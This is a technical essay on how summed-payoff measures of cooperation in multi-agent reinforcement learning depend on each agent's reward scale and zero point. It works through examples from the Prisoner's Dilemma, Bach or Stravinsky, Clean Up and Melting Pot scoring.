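# Interpersonal utility comparison and reward scaling when cooperation is judged by summed payoffs

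## What a sum of payoffs assumes

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement that one agent's gain or level of well-being is larger than, equal to or smaller than another's. Economists have long disputed whether such judgements rest on anything beyond the values of the person making them. Researchers who study cooperation among artificial agents make these judgements routinely, because they usually score a group by adding up its members' payoffs, which counts a unit of payoff the same whoever gets it.

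The usual model is the Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared changing environment and each receives its own reward at every step. At step *t* the agents choose their actions simultaneously, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and on all the actions, and agent *i* receives a reward $r_{i,t}$. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions from what it has observed, and a joint policy is one policy for each agent, taken together. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Learning algorithms often discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some γ below 1. For *n* agents and an episode of *H* steps, the collective return of a joint policy π is

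$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{i,t}\right]$$

The inner sum adds up one agent's rewards over time to give its return. Those rewards all come from a single reward function, and the agent itself trades a reward now against a reward later. The outer sum adds up the returns of different agents. No agent in the game trades one agent's return against another's, so the exchange rate between returns has to come from something other than the agents' own trade-offs.

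*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) uses this double sum "to measure cooperation". Its agents maximise discounted returns but the score is undiscounted, so a joint policy whose rewards come late can score higher than one the agents would prefer. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) instead adds up discounted returns, without weights, and uses the sum as part of its definition of "cooperate". One of its test environments is Clean Up, in which seven agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they harvest, and apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Clean Up is a sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly although all do better if all cooperate. Willis and colleagues' formal definition has three conditions. An agent's cooperation must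 raise the collective return whatever the others do, defection must benefit the individual agent in at least some circumstances, and every agent must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Only the condition on collective return compares one agent's reward with another's.

### Why cooperation research adds payoffs

Summing payoffs is appealing partly because it reduces a list of returns to one number, which an algorithm can maximise and a researcher can plot. A sum also ranks outcomes that weaker criteria, such as Pareto efficiency, leave unranked. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative makes some agent better off without making another worse off. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the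 other player gets 0. Three of the four outcomes are Pareto-efficient, including the two in which one player exploits the other. The sum ranks mutual cooperation highest, with a total of 6, followed by exploitation with 5 and mutual defection with 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (an outcome from which neither player gains by deviating alone).

An outcome that maximises the sum of payoffs is always Pareto-efficient, because any alternative that gave one agent more and no agent less would have a higher total. Some other plausible-looking scores lack this property. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome in which two agents have losses of 1 and 2 with one in which each has a loss of 3. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, so a designer who minimised it would choose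 the second, which is worse for both agents.

The sum is also anonymous, meaning that the total stays the same if two agents swap payoffs. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, list anonymity among the basic requirements on a social ranking and show that the utilitarian sum meets it. Hall and colleagues treat it as optional, since some systems give certain agents priority by design. Anonymity applies to payoffs after they have been given numbers, so the sum is still anonymous even if an agent whose rewards run into the hundreds affects the total far more than one whose rewards run from 0 to 1.

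A common complaint about the sum is that it ignores how payoffs are distributed. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes a weighted or unweighted sum as the usual formal version of altruism in multi-agent learning, and criticizes it for ignoring who bears the sacrifices. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adds the return of the worst-off agent as a second objective. But identifying the worst-off agent requires comparing how well off different agents are, which the sum does not require. A concern about units is therefore no reason to replace the sum with the minimum.

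### What a utility number contains

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. These numbers are the agent's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

Suppose an agent prefers ten apples to four and four to none. Set the utility of none at 0 and of ten at 1, then offer a choice between four apples for certain and a gamble that yields ten apples with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. If the agent is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, four apples have a utility of 0.7. This number describes the agent's choices under risk and need not be proportional to the number of apples. When a designer builds a learning agent to maximise expected return, the return is the agent's utility function. With a reward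 of 1 per apple, that agent would be indifferent at *p* = 0.4.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, none, four and ten apples have utilities of 5, 12 and 15. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, the same as four apples, so the agent is still indifferent. In general, replacing *u* with *a*·*u* + *b*, where *a* is positive, is called a positive affine transformation. It changes the scale (*a*) and the zero point (*b*) of the utility function, and every gamble's expected utility goes from $\mathbb{E}[u]$ to $a\,\mathbb{E}[u]+b$. The ranking of gambles stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices as before, and we cannot tell from those choices, however many we observe, which version is right.

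The same holds for rewards in a Markov game. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by 10 multiplies its return by 10, and adding a constant to each reward adds a fixed amount to its return if every episode has the same length. Neither change affects any agent's best responses to the others, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. If the agent can end an episode early, however, adding a constant may change its behaviour, because a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes.

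Ratios between one agent's own gains stay the same under every such change, so they are meaningful. Going from no apples to four is worth 7/3 as much to the agent as going from four to ten, whether the utilities are 0, 0.7 and 1 or 5, 12 and 15. But *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which concerns households that feed solar power into a grid, points out that when households have separate scales and zero points, nobody can tell whether a gain of two units for one household is better or worse than a gain of one unit for another.

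### Which comparisons each rule needs

Comparing payoffs across agents is like comparing temperatures across two weather stations whose thermometers have unlabelled marks. An observer at one station can tell which of two days was warmer and, if the marks are evenly spaced, whether Monday's rise was twice Tuesday's. To tell which station warmed more, the observer must know that a degree is the same size at both. To tell which is warmer, the observer must also know how the zeros line up.

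Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking, classify these cases by which changes to the numbers would lose no information. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) match several of these cases with the aggregation rules they permit. The table restates their results in terms of utilities rather than costs and adds the purely ordinal case from Blackorby and Bossert.

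| What is comparable | Changes that lose no information | A statement that makes sense | Rule available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order within one agent | A separate increasing function for each agent | Agent 1 prefers x to y | None that is anonymous |
| Differences within one agent | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | Agent 1's first gain is twice its second | Product of gains over a fixed benchmark |
| Differences across agents (unit comparability) | $a u_i + b_i$ | Agent 1 gains more than agent 2 loses | Sum |
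| Levels across agents | One increasing function for all | Agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 | Minimum |
| Levels and differences across agents | $a u_i + b$ | Both of the statements about two agents | Sum, minimum and some mixtures |

Suppose outcome x gives two agents utilities of 1 and 7, and outcome y gives them 4 and 3. Then x has the higher sum (8 to 7), but y has the higher minimum (3 to 1) and the higher product (12 to 7).

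Adding 10 to both of the first agent's utilities changes nothing about what that agent wants. Outcome x still has the larger sum, 18 to 17, because both totals rise by the same amount, but the larger minimum switches from y to x, 7 to 3. If the first agent's original utilities are instead multiplied by ten, the larger sum switches from x to y, 43 to 17, while y keeps the larger product, 120 to 70, because both products grow by the same factor. Taking the square root of all four original utilities also switches the larger sum from x to y, while y keeps the larger minimum, because a square root preserves the order of the utilities but changes the relative sizes of the differences between them.

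So the sum requires a common unit but, while the set of agents is fixed, no common zero. The minimum requires utility levels to be comparable across agents, but differences in utility need not be meaningful. The product requires neither a common unit nor common levels, but it requires a zero for each agent. Adding 10 to the first agent's utilities also reverses the product's ranking, unless the benchmark for measuring that agent's gains rises by 10 too. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) lists the product only under the stronger assumption that all agents share a scale and have a true zero, which is sufficient but not necessary. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example using the price of anarchy, which measures how far selfish play falls short of the best attainable welfare. Rescaling one player's utility changes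 this measure when welfare is a sum but not when it is a product.

Shilov and colleagues also collect results that show when a collective ranking must follow a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose the ranking must favour any outcome that every agent prefers, and must compare two outcomes using only the agents' utilities at those outcomes (economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives). If units are comparable but levels are not, the ranking must follow a weighted sum. Anonymity then makes the weights equal. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum from assumptions about gambles, and it also does not determine the weights. Multiplying an agent's utility by a welfare weight has the same effect on the total as changing its unit, so the choice of units sets implicit weights even in an "unweighted" sum.

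If utilities cannot be compared across agents, the only kind of ranking that meets the same two requirements and continuity (small changes in utility must not cause jumps in the ranking) is dictatorship, which follows one agent's utility and ignores the rest. Kenneth Arrow proved a result of this kind for purely ordinal preferences, and Amartya Sen showed that knowing the size of each agent's own gains does not help. Blackorby and Bossert explain why. For any two outcomes and any increasing function of one agent's utility, some positive affine transformation gives the same two values as that function, because two points determine a straight line. A ranking that ignores every agent's scale and zero must therefore ignore everything except how each agent orders the two outcomes, so Arrow's result applies. The product avoids this result because its benchmark enters every comparison as a third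 point, which relaxes the independence requirement.

### Meaning, measurement and stipulation

The theorems show what a given degree of comparability permits, but not whether the agents in question have that degree of comparability. Whether "agent 1 gains more than agent 2 loses" means anything depends on what one takes utility to be. If utility only summarizes one agent's choices, the sentence has no meaning until someone adds a standard for comparing the two agents.

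A comparison can have a clear meaning and still be hard to measure. Shilov and colleagues mention a farm's yield as a function of the water it receives, which depends on complex models and unknown parameters. Agents' own reports may be inaccurate, because customers who declare their own electricity needs, for example, have a reason to exaggerate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have individuals report utilities between the same lower and upper bounds, but point out that this does not make the reports comparable.

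Good measurement does not settle who may decide what counts. Hall and colleagues describe a grid operator who must cut back the output of several solar producers. The operator could minimise the total energy lost, minimise the largest individual loss, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts each producer may still feed in. All three rules use the same readings in the same physical unit, but they weigh one producer's loss against another's differently. The readings do not determine that weighting, though laws and grid regulations do in part. Shilov and colleagues allow the level of comparability itself to be a political decision, as when a traffic authority decides whether vehicles that have already been delayed should get priority.

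In a simulated game, whoever writes the reward function makes that decision, often without saying so. Another environment that Willis and colleagues use has several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a blue one gives the eater nothing and the other agents 3 in total. Eating a blue mushroom therefore adds three times as much to the collective return as eating a red one, because the designers chose those numbers. In Clean Up, each apple gives its harvester 1, so the undiscounted collective return is a count of apples that anyone can check. Treating that count as a measure of how well the group is doing also assumes that an apple is worth the same to every agent.

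## How rescaling one agent's reward changes which behaviour counts as cooperative

Changing the units of one player's reward can change which joint action has the highest collective return, even in a game with two players and two actions each. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game of this size in which each player picks B or S (for Bach or Stravinsky). If both pick B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2. If they pick differently, both get nothing. Both players want to match, but player 1 prefers to match on B and player 2 on S.

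Multiplying all of player 2's rewards by a positive number *k* doesn't change player 2's preferences, but it makes the total 4 + *k* when both play B and 2 + 2*k* when both play S. With *k* = 1, B has the higher total, 5 to 4. With *k* = 2, the totals are equal at 6, and with *k* = 3, S has the higher total, 8 to 7. The switch comes at *k* = 2 because moving from S to B adds 2 to player 1's reward and subtracts *k* from player 2's.

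Stastny and colleagues also consider a more lopsided game, with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). They call the second equilibrium unreasonable because no impartial (anonymous) welfare function would rank it above the first. But that verdict depends on the units. If player 2's rewards are multiplied by 20, the payoffs become (15, 200) and (1, 220), and the unweighted sum, which is impartial, is higher for the second equilibrium (221 versus 215).

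Whether a game is symmetric depends on the units too. In standard Bach or Stravinsky, the two matching outcomes give rewards of (3, 2) and (2, 3), and Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial welfare function selects a fair coin toss between them. Multiplying player 2's rewards by *k* changes the totals to 3 + 2*k* and 2 + 3*k*, so player 1's preferred outcome has the higher total when *k* is below 1, and player 2's does when *k* is above 1.

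Stastny and colleagues mainly consider developers who separately train agents to maximise different welfare functions, and in their training experiments such agents often failed to cooperate. Developers who both maximise the sum could run into the same failure if they measure rewards in different units. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), a developer who records player 2's rewards at *k* = 1 would train player 1 to play B, while one who records them at *k* = 3 would train player 2 to play S, and both agents would get nothing when they played each other.

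### A cooperator that becomes a defector

Neither action in Bach or Stravinsky is cooperative in itself, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has an action that everyone calls cooperation. It therefore shows more clearly how changing the units affects which action counts as cooperative. Altmann and colleagues use a version with negative payoffs. The table gives the summed payoffs for their version and for the same game with player 1's rewards multiplied by 3.

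| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs, *k* = 1 | Total, *k* = 1 | Payoffs, *k* = 3 | Total, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −1 | −2 | −3, −1 | −4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, 0 | −3 | −9, 0 | −9 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −3 | −3 | 0, −3 | −3 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −2 | −4 | −6, −2 | −8 |

In the original game, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. When player 1's rewards are multiplied by *k* = 3, the total is highest when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates.

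Whatever player 2 does, cooperating lowers player 1's reward by one original unit and raises player 2's by two units. When player 1's reward is multiplied by *k*, its cooperation changes the collective return by 2 − *k*, which is negative when *k* is above 2. Player 2's cooperation lowers its own reward by one unit and raises player 1's by two original units, so it changes the collective return by 2*k* − 1, which is negative when *k* is below 1/2. Both players' cooperation raises the collective return only when *k* is between 1/2 and 2.

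Suppose a researcher scores each agent by how much its action raises the collective return compared with its other action. A player 1 that always cooperates scores +1 in the original game and −1 when *k* = 3, while one that always defects goes from −1 to +1. The researcher would therefore reclassify the cooperator as a defector and vice versa, even though neither agent's behaviour nor player 2's payoffs had changed.

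Altmann and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments. Because they change the rewards during training, they measure cooperation in this game by the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate, which a change of units does not affect. Somebody must still decide beforehand which action is cooperative. Their reward changes also apply the same multiplier and constant to every agent at any given time, which would not reorder the totals.

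The repeated game has a further condition, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The condition can be read as a claim about one player's payoffs or about the two players' total. For one player, it means that steady mutual cooperation gives that player a higher payoff than alternating between exploiting and being exploited. This is true for every *k*, because *k* multiplies both sides. For the total, it means that mutual cooperation produces a higher sum than exploitation, which is false when *k* = 3 and player 1 exploits player 2. The two readings coincide in the original game only because its payoffs are symmetric.

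### The definition of a Markov social dilemma

Willis and colleagues' definition of a Markov social dilemma has the same problem. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a single-step Markov game, so their three conditions apply to it directly, and the original version meets all three.

With *k* = 3, two of the conditions still hold. Player 1 gains by defecting (0 instead of −3 against a cooperator), and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (−3 versus −6 for player 1, and −1 versus −2 for player 2). But the condition on collective return fails, because player 1's cooperation now lowers the total by 1.

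Renaming player 1's defection as cooperation would satisfy the condition on collective return. But a Markov social dilemma also requires player 1 to gain in some circumstances from the action now called defection, and player 1 never does. The rescaled game is therefore not a Markov social dilemma under any labelling, although each player faces the same temptation as before.

Willis and colleagues use the definition to measure how much agents must care about each other before they all cooperate. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate. With *n* agents it is at least 1/*n*, because at *s* = 1/*n* every agent receives an equal share of the total, which cooperation raises by definition.

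In the Prisoner's Dilemma with player 1's rewards multiplied by *k*, cooperating changes player 1's reward after the exchange by −*sk* + 2(1 − *s*). Player 1 therefore prefers to cooperate if *s* is below 2/(2 + *k*), and player 2 does if *s* is below 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*). Both limits are 2/3 when *k* = 1. When *k* = 1.5, player 1's limit falls to about 0.57, so the same dilemma appears to require more concern for others. When *k* = 3, it falls to 0.4, below the supposed minimum of 1/2, so sharing rewards equally would lead player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate.

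When Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level in larger games, they count a joint policy as fully cooperative if its collective return matches that of agents trained on an equal share of the total. By this test, the fully cooperative outcome in the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma would be one-sided exploitation.

### Moving along the efficient frontier

Both games follow a general pattern, which is easiest to see by plotting one agent's return against the other's. If the agents can use a shared random draw to choose between joint policies, they can achieve any weighted average of two feasible pairs of returns. The feasible pairs therefore form a convex set, which has no dents or holes. The Pareto-efficient pairs make up its upper-right edge, called the efficient frontier.

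If the agents' rewards are multiplied by $k_1$ and $k_2$, the summed payoff is $k_1R_1+k_2R_2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the original returns. On a plot with $R_1$ on the horizontal axis, return pairs with the same total lie on a line with slope $-k_1/k_2$. The best joint policy gives the returns at the point where the highest such line touches the set of achievable pairs. Changing one agent's scale tilts the lines, so the highest one can touch the set at a different point.

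In a finite game with two agents, the feasible set is a polygon (with more agents, it is a polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent). The outcome with the highest total therefore stays at one corner for a range of scales, and jumps to the next corner when the line of equal totals becomes parallel to the edge between them. The frontier of the Prisoner's Dilemma has corners at (−3, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −3). If the first agent's reward is multiplied by *k*, the first corner has the highest total when *k* is below 1/2, the second when *k* is between 1/2 and 2, and the third when *k* is above 2. Each of the game's efficient pure outcomes, including exploitation in either direction, therefore has the highest total at some scale.

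On a curved frontier, the pair of returns with the highest sum moves smoothly as one agent's reward is rescaled. Suppose the frontier is a quarter of a circle of radius 1. With equal scales, that pair is about (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying the second agent's reward by 3 moves it to about (0.32, 0.95) in the original units.

The movement never goes against the agent whose scale has increased. Let *x* be a maximizer when agent 1's multiplier is *k*, and *y* a maximizer when it is a larger number *k′*. Then

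$$k x_1+x_2\ \ge\ k y_1+y_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad k' y_1+y_2\ \ge\ k' x_1+x_2$$

Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives $(k'-k)(y_1-x_1)\ge 0$, so agent 1 gets at least as much at *y* as at *x*, in its original units. The same argument works for any number of agents, with $x_2$ and $y_2$ standing for the other agents' combined returns. As *k* grows without limit, the total comes to depend almost entirely on agent 1's return.

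Almost any efficient point can be made to maximize the summed payoffs by a suitable choice of reward scales. If *x* is efficient, no feasible point gives every agent more than *x* does. The set of points that would give every agent more is convex, and so is the feasible set. Since the two sets do not overlap, a straight line (or a hyperplane, for more than two agents) separates them. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights of a sum that *x* maximizes. No weight can be negative, because the region above *x* extends indefinitely in every agent's favour.

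A weight can be zero, however, and multiplying an agent's rewards by zero would erase its preferences. At the end of the quarter circle where agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 0, the separating line gives agent 2 no weight. Any positive weight for agent 2, however small, moves the maximizer away from that end. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses such points and cites a 1953 theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that every efficient point is a limit of points that maximize sums with positive weights.

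These limiting cases do not arise in finite games. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that every efficient payoff vector of a finite game maximizes some weighted sum of payoffs with strictly positive weights, because the feasible set is a polytope. The same is true of a Markov game with finitely many states, observations and actions and a fixed number of steps if the agents can randomize jointly, because such a game has finitely many deterministic joint policies.

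Without joint randomization, some efficient outcomes may not have the highest total under any rescaling. If the only feasible payoffs are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), then (1, 1) is efficient, but giving 4 to the agent with the larger multiplier always produces a higher total than giving each agent 1.

Arieli and colleagues also show why the relative scales should stay the same across situations. In their model, a random state of the world determines the payoffs, and a plan for all states is efficient only if its choice in every state maximizes the weighted sum of payoffs under the same weights. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice, and a designer maximizes the total each time but multiplies player 1's rewards by *k* = 1/4 in the first game and *k* = 3 in the second. The designer would have player 2 exploit player 1 in the first game and player 1 exploit player 2 in the second.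 Each would average −1.5 in original units, whereas mutual cooperation in both games would give each −1. Any fixed value of *k* would have avoided an outcome that is worse for both.

Mismatched scales can also matter when artificial agents act for people. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which each person (the principal) delegates to one machine agent. They prove that if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and the agents maximize the sum of their own utilities, the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. But that outcome is guaranteed to maximize the principals' total utility only if the ratio of the principal's utility scale to the agent's is the same for every principal-agent pair.

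In the first game in this section, if the principals' payoffs are (4, 1) and (2, 2) but player 2's agent has utilities three times its principal's, the agents will choose S, and the principals will get a total of 4 instead of 5. Sourbut and colleagues found similar losses in randomly generated games with four players and uneven ratios, even when each agent shared its principal's preferences and the agents achieved their own highest total.

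### What a change of scale leaves alone

The outcome with the highest total is Pareto-efficient whatever positive scales are used. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection never has the highest total, because its total is negative and twice that of mutual cooperation at every *k*. Rescaling can still move mutual defection above a Pareto-efficient outcome. With *k* = 3, mutual defection totals −8, while player 2's exploitation of player 1 totals −9.

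Sourbut and colleagues suggest treating cooperation among agents as mutual gain, a change that makes some better off and none worse off. This definition doesn't require a common unit of utility, and under it the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is cooperative at every *k*. But it doesn't rank efficient outcomes against each other. In their account, welfare weights provide an "orientation" that selects one.

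Best responses and Nash equilibria also stay the same. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), both matching outcomes are equilibria at every *k*, and so is the mixed strategy profile in which player 1 plays B with probability 2/3 and player 2 plays B with probability 1/3.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows more generally that best responses also stay the same if we add or subtract an amount from a player's payoffs that depends only on what the other players do. Among transformations that change each player's payoff separately at each outcome, the only ones that preserve the best responses, or the equilibria, of every game are those that multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number, add or subtract such an amount, or do both.

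Adding an amount that depends on the other players' actions to one player's reward does more than change its units. Suppose player 1 in the original Prisoner's Dilemma gets an extra 10 whenever player 2 defects. Player 1 cannot influence that bonus, so both players still do best by defecting. But player 1 now wants player 2 to defect, and the total is highest (7) when player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. That outcome pays (7, 0), which is better for both players than the (−1, −1) they get from mutual cooperation. We therefore cannot tell from equilibrium play in such a game which outcomes are efficient.

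### When an added constant matters

Adding a fixed constant to an agent's rewards is less disruptive than multiplying them. If agent *i* receives an extra $b_i$ at each of *H* steps, the undiscounted collective return rises by

$$H\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

for every joint policy. The constants may differ between agents, and the ranking of joint policies stays the same. Discounting changes the size of the increase but not the conclusion. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the amount for a single agent's task with no fixed end: adding *b* to every reward raises the optimal values by *b*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and does not alter the optimal policy.

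The increase is the same for every joint policy only if *H* and the set of agents are fixed. In Altmann and colleagues' version of Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only if agents leave some unpicked, 12 agents each lose 0.01 per step. Episodes last 250 steps, so the penalty always lowers the collective return by 30 and favours no joint policy. If episodes instead ended when the last apple was picked, agents that picked it at step 100 would lose only 12 in total. This would give them an advantage of 18, equal to the reward for 18 apples, over agents that kept apples growing for all 250 steps. Removing the penalty would remove this advantage and might change which joint policy was best.

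Comparisons between groups of different sizes raise a similar problem. Willis and colleagues train agents in groups that start with one member and grow, and plot the total reward for each size. In Commons Harvest, a game with the same kind of regrowth, a single agent achieved the highest total, and performance collapsed with five to seven agents. Over their 2,000-step episodes, giving each agent an extra reward of 0.1 per step would add 200 to the undiscounted total for one agent and 1,400 for seven. This would reverse any lead of less than 1,200 that the single agent had over the group of seven.

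If the same constant is added to every agent's reward, dividing the total by the number of agents makes the increase the same for every group size. If the constants differ, the increase in the average depends on which agents are in the group. The choice of zero point can therefore affect whether adding another agent appears to make the group better or worse off, even though it doesn't affect which joint policy is best for a fixed group.

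## Collective return as a benchmark score

In the commons game, as in Harvest, apples regrow only if agents leave some unpicked. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained groups of independent agents on this game. They argued that no single number can adequately track a group whose members' interests partly conflict, so they used four. For *n* agents and an episode of *H* steps, with $R_i$ for agent *i*'s undiscounted return, these are

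$$\text{efficiency}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i}R_i\right]\qquad \text{equality}=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R_i-R_j|}{2n\sum_i R_i}$$

$$\text{sustainability}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar t_i\right]\qquad \text{peace}=\mathbb{E}\left[n-\frac{1}{H}\sum_i q_i\right]$$

Efficiency is the collective return per step. Equality is one minus the Gini index, so it is 1 when all returns are the same and 1/*n* when one agent gets everything. In the formula for sustainability, $\bar t_i$ is the average step at which agent *i* receives a positive reward, which is late if apples last through the episode. Agents can hit each other with a beam that puts the target in time-out for 25 steps. Agent *i* spends $q_i$ steps in time-out, and peace is the average number of agents in play.

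Suppose two agents play for ten steps and each apple is worth 1. The first agent picks an apple on each of steps 1 to 6. The second picks one on step 6, spends steps 7 to 9 in a shortened time-out, and picks another on step 10. The table gives the four measures for this episode and for the same behaviour with different rewards.

| Change to the rewards | Returns | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
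|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 1.7 |
| Second agent's multiplied by 3 | 6, 6 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 5.75 | 1.7 |
| Both agents' multiplied by 3 | 18, 6 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 added per step for both | 7, 3 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 5.50 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 deducted per step for both | 5, 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 5.75 | 1.7 |

Tripling the second agent's rewards produces perfect equality, although the first agent still picks three times as many apples. Tripling both agents' rewards doesn't change equality, because the gap between them grows in proportion to the total. The peace measure doesn't use rewards, and sustainability depends only on which rewards are positive, so rescaling changes neither. However, adding a small bonus to every step makes every step count as a successful harvest when sustainability is calculated.

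Adding the same constant to every agent's return never changes which joint policy has the highest total, but it can change which has the highest equality. Suppose one policy gives two agents returns of (20, 8) and another gives them (6, 2). Their equality scores are 0.79 and 0.75. Adding 10 to each return gives (30, 18) and (16, 12), which score 0.88 and 0.93. The order reverses because equality measures gaps as a share of the total, which depends on where zero is set.

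Negative returns cause more trouble because they can make equality negative. Deducting 0.35 per step in the example leaves returns of 2.5 and −1.5, for which the formula gives an equality of −1. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) replaces negative returns with 0 before calculating equality. This keeps the result between 1/*n* and 1, but an agent that loses 1 then counts the same as one that loses 50.

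Perolat and colleagues had good reason not to rely on efficiency alone. For about 900 training episodes, their agents mostly left enough apples to regrow. Then they learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and at the low point they collected less than half as many per episode as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned to knock each other out of play, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Someone looking only at the collective return would have seen the recovery but not the fighting that led to it.

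### What an apple hides

Perolat and colleagues describe the fall in efficiency as a fall in the number of apples collected. They can do this because an apple gives the same reward to whoever picks it, as it does in Clean Up. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Clean Up in which cleaning the river carries no penalty, so an agent that cleans loses only the apples it could have picked in the meantime. A researcher can therefore report the collective return of either game without mentioning utility, and readers are unlikely to ask why every agent's apples count equally.

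The question is harder to avoid when agents have private costs. Suppose that in a variant of Clean Up, each agent gets 1 per apple, but cleaning costs agent A 0.2 and agent B 0.8. If one of them must clean so that the other can eat an apple, the total is 0.8 when A cleans and 0.2 when B does. Now divide B's rewards by 4, so that an apple gives B 0.25 and cleaning costs it 0.2. B's preferences haven't changed, but the total is now 0.05 when A cleans and 0.8 when B does. On the first scale, B appears to especially dislike cleaning, and on the second, it appears not to care much for apples. B's behaviour is consistent with both, but maximising the total requires A to clean on the first scale and B to clean on the second.

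Different tastes have the same effect. Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, has sixteen players. Eight prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player gets 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates the field, so the players gain by agreeing on a colour. If everyone eats the same number of berries, an all-red field and an all-green field each yield an average of 1.5 per berry. Doubling all the rewards of the players who prefer red raises these averages to 2.5 and 2, so planting green would now look like a failure to cooperate. The two fields tie in the original game because the designers gave both groups the same numbers, which is natural when the groups are mirror images of each other.

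Agapiou and colleagues also let a game assign its players different roles, which may differ in what players see and what actions they can take. If two roles earn rewards for different kinds of event, they have no shared item like the apple to fix the exchange rate between their rewards, so only the designer's choice of numbers sets it.

Whether a game is zero-sum depends on how each player's rewards are scaled. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the collective return cannot be the main score for all their games because it is always zero in zero-sum games. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1. Multiplying player 1's rewards by 3 makes the total 2 when player 1 wins and −2 when player 1 loses. Both players' best strategies stay the same, but player 2 can now raise the collective return by losing on purpose.

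### Melting Pot's normalized scores

Melting Pot tests whether trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Each test scenario puts some agents from the population under evaluation (the focal agents) into a game with bots they never met in training. The 2021 version had about 85 scenarios, and version 2.0 has more than 250. The main score is the average return of the focal agents, excluding the bots. This involves no comparison between agents if a scenario has only one focal agent. When there are several, the score is their summed return divided by their number, so their returns must be in a common unit, as they must be for the collective return.

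Raw returns vary greatly from game to game. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescale the average focal return $\bar R$ in each scenario to

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar R-\bar R_{\min}}{\bar R_{\max}-\bar R_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the results of the worst and best agents tested. Two reference agents are meant to supply these limits. One picks actions at random. The other, called an exploiter, trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return.

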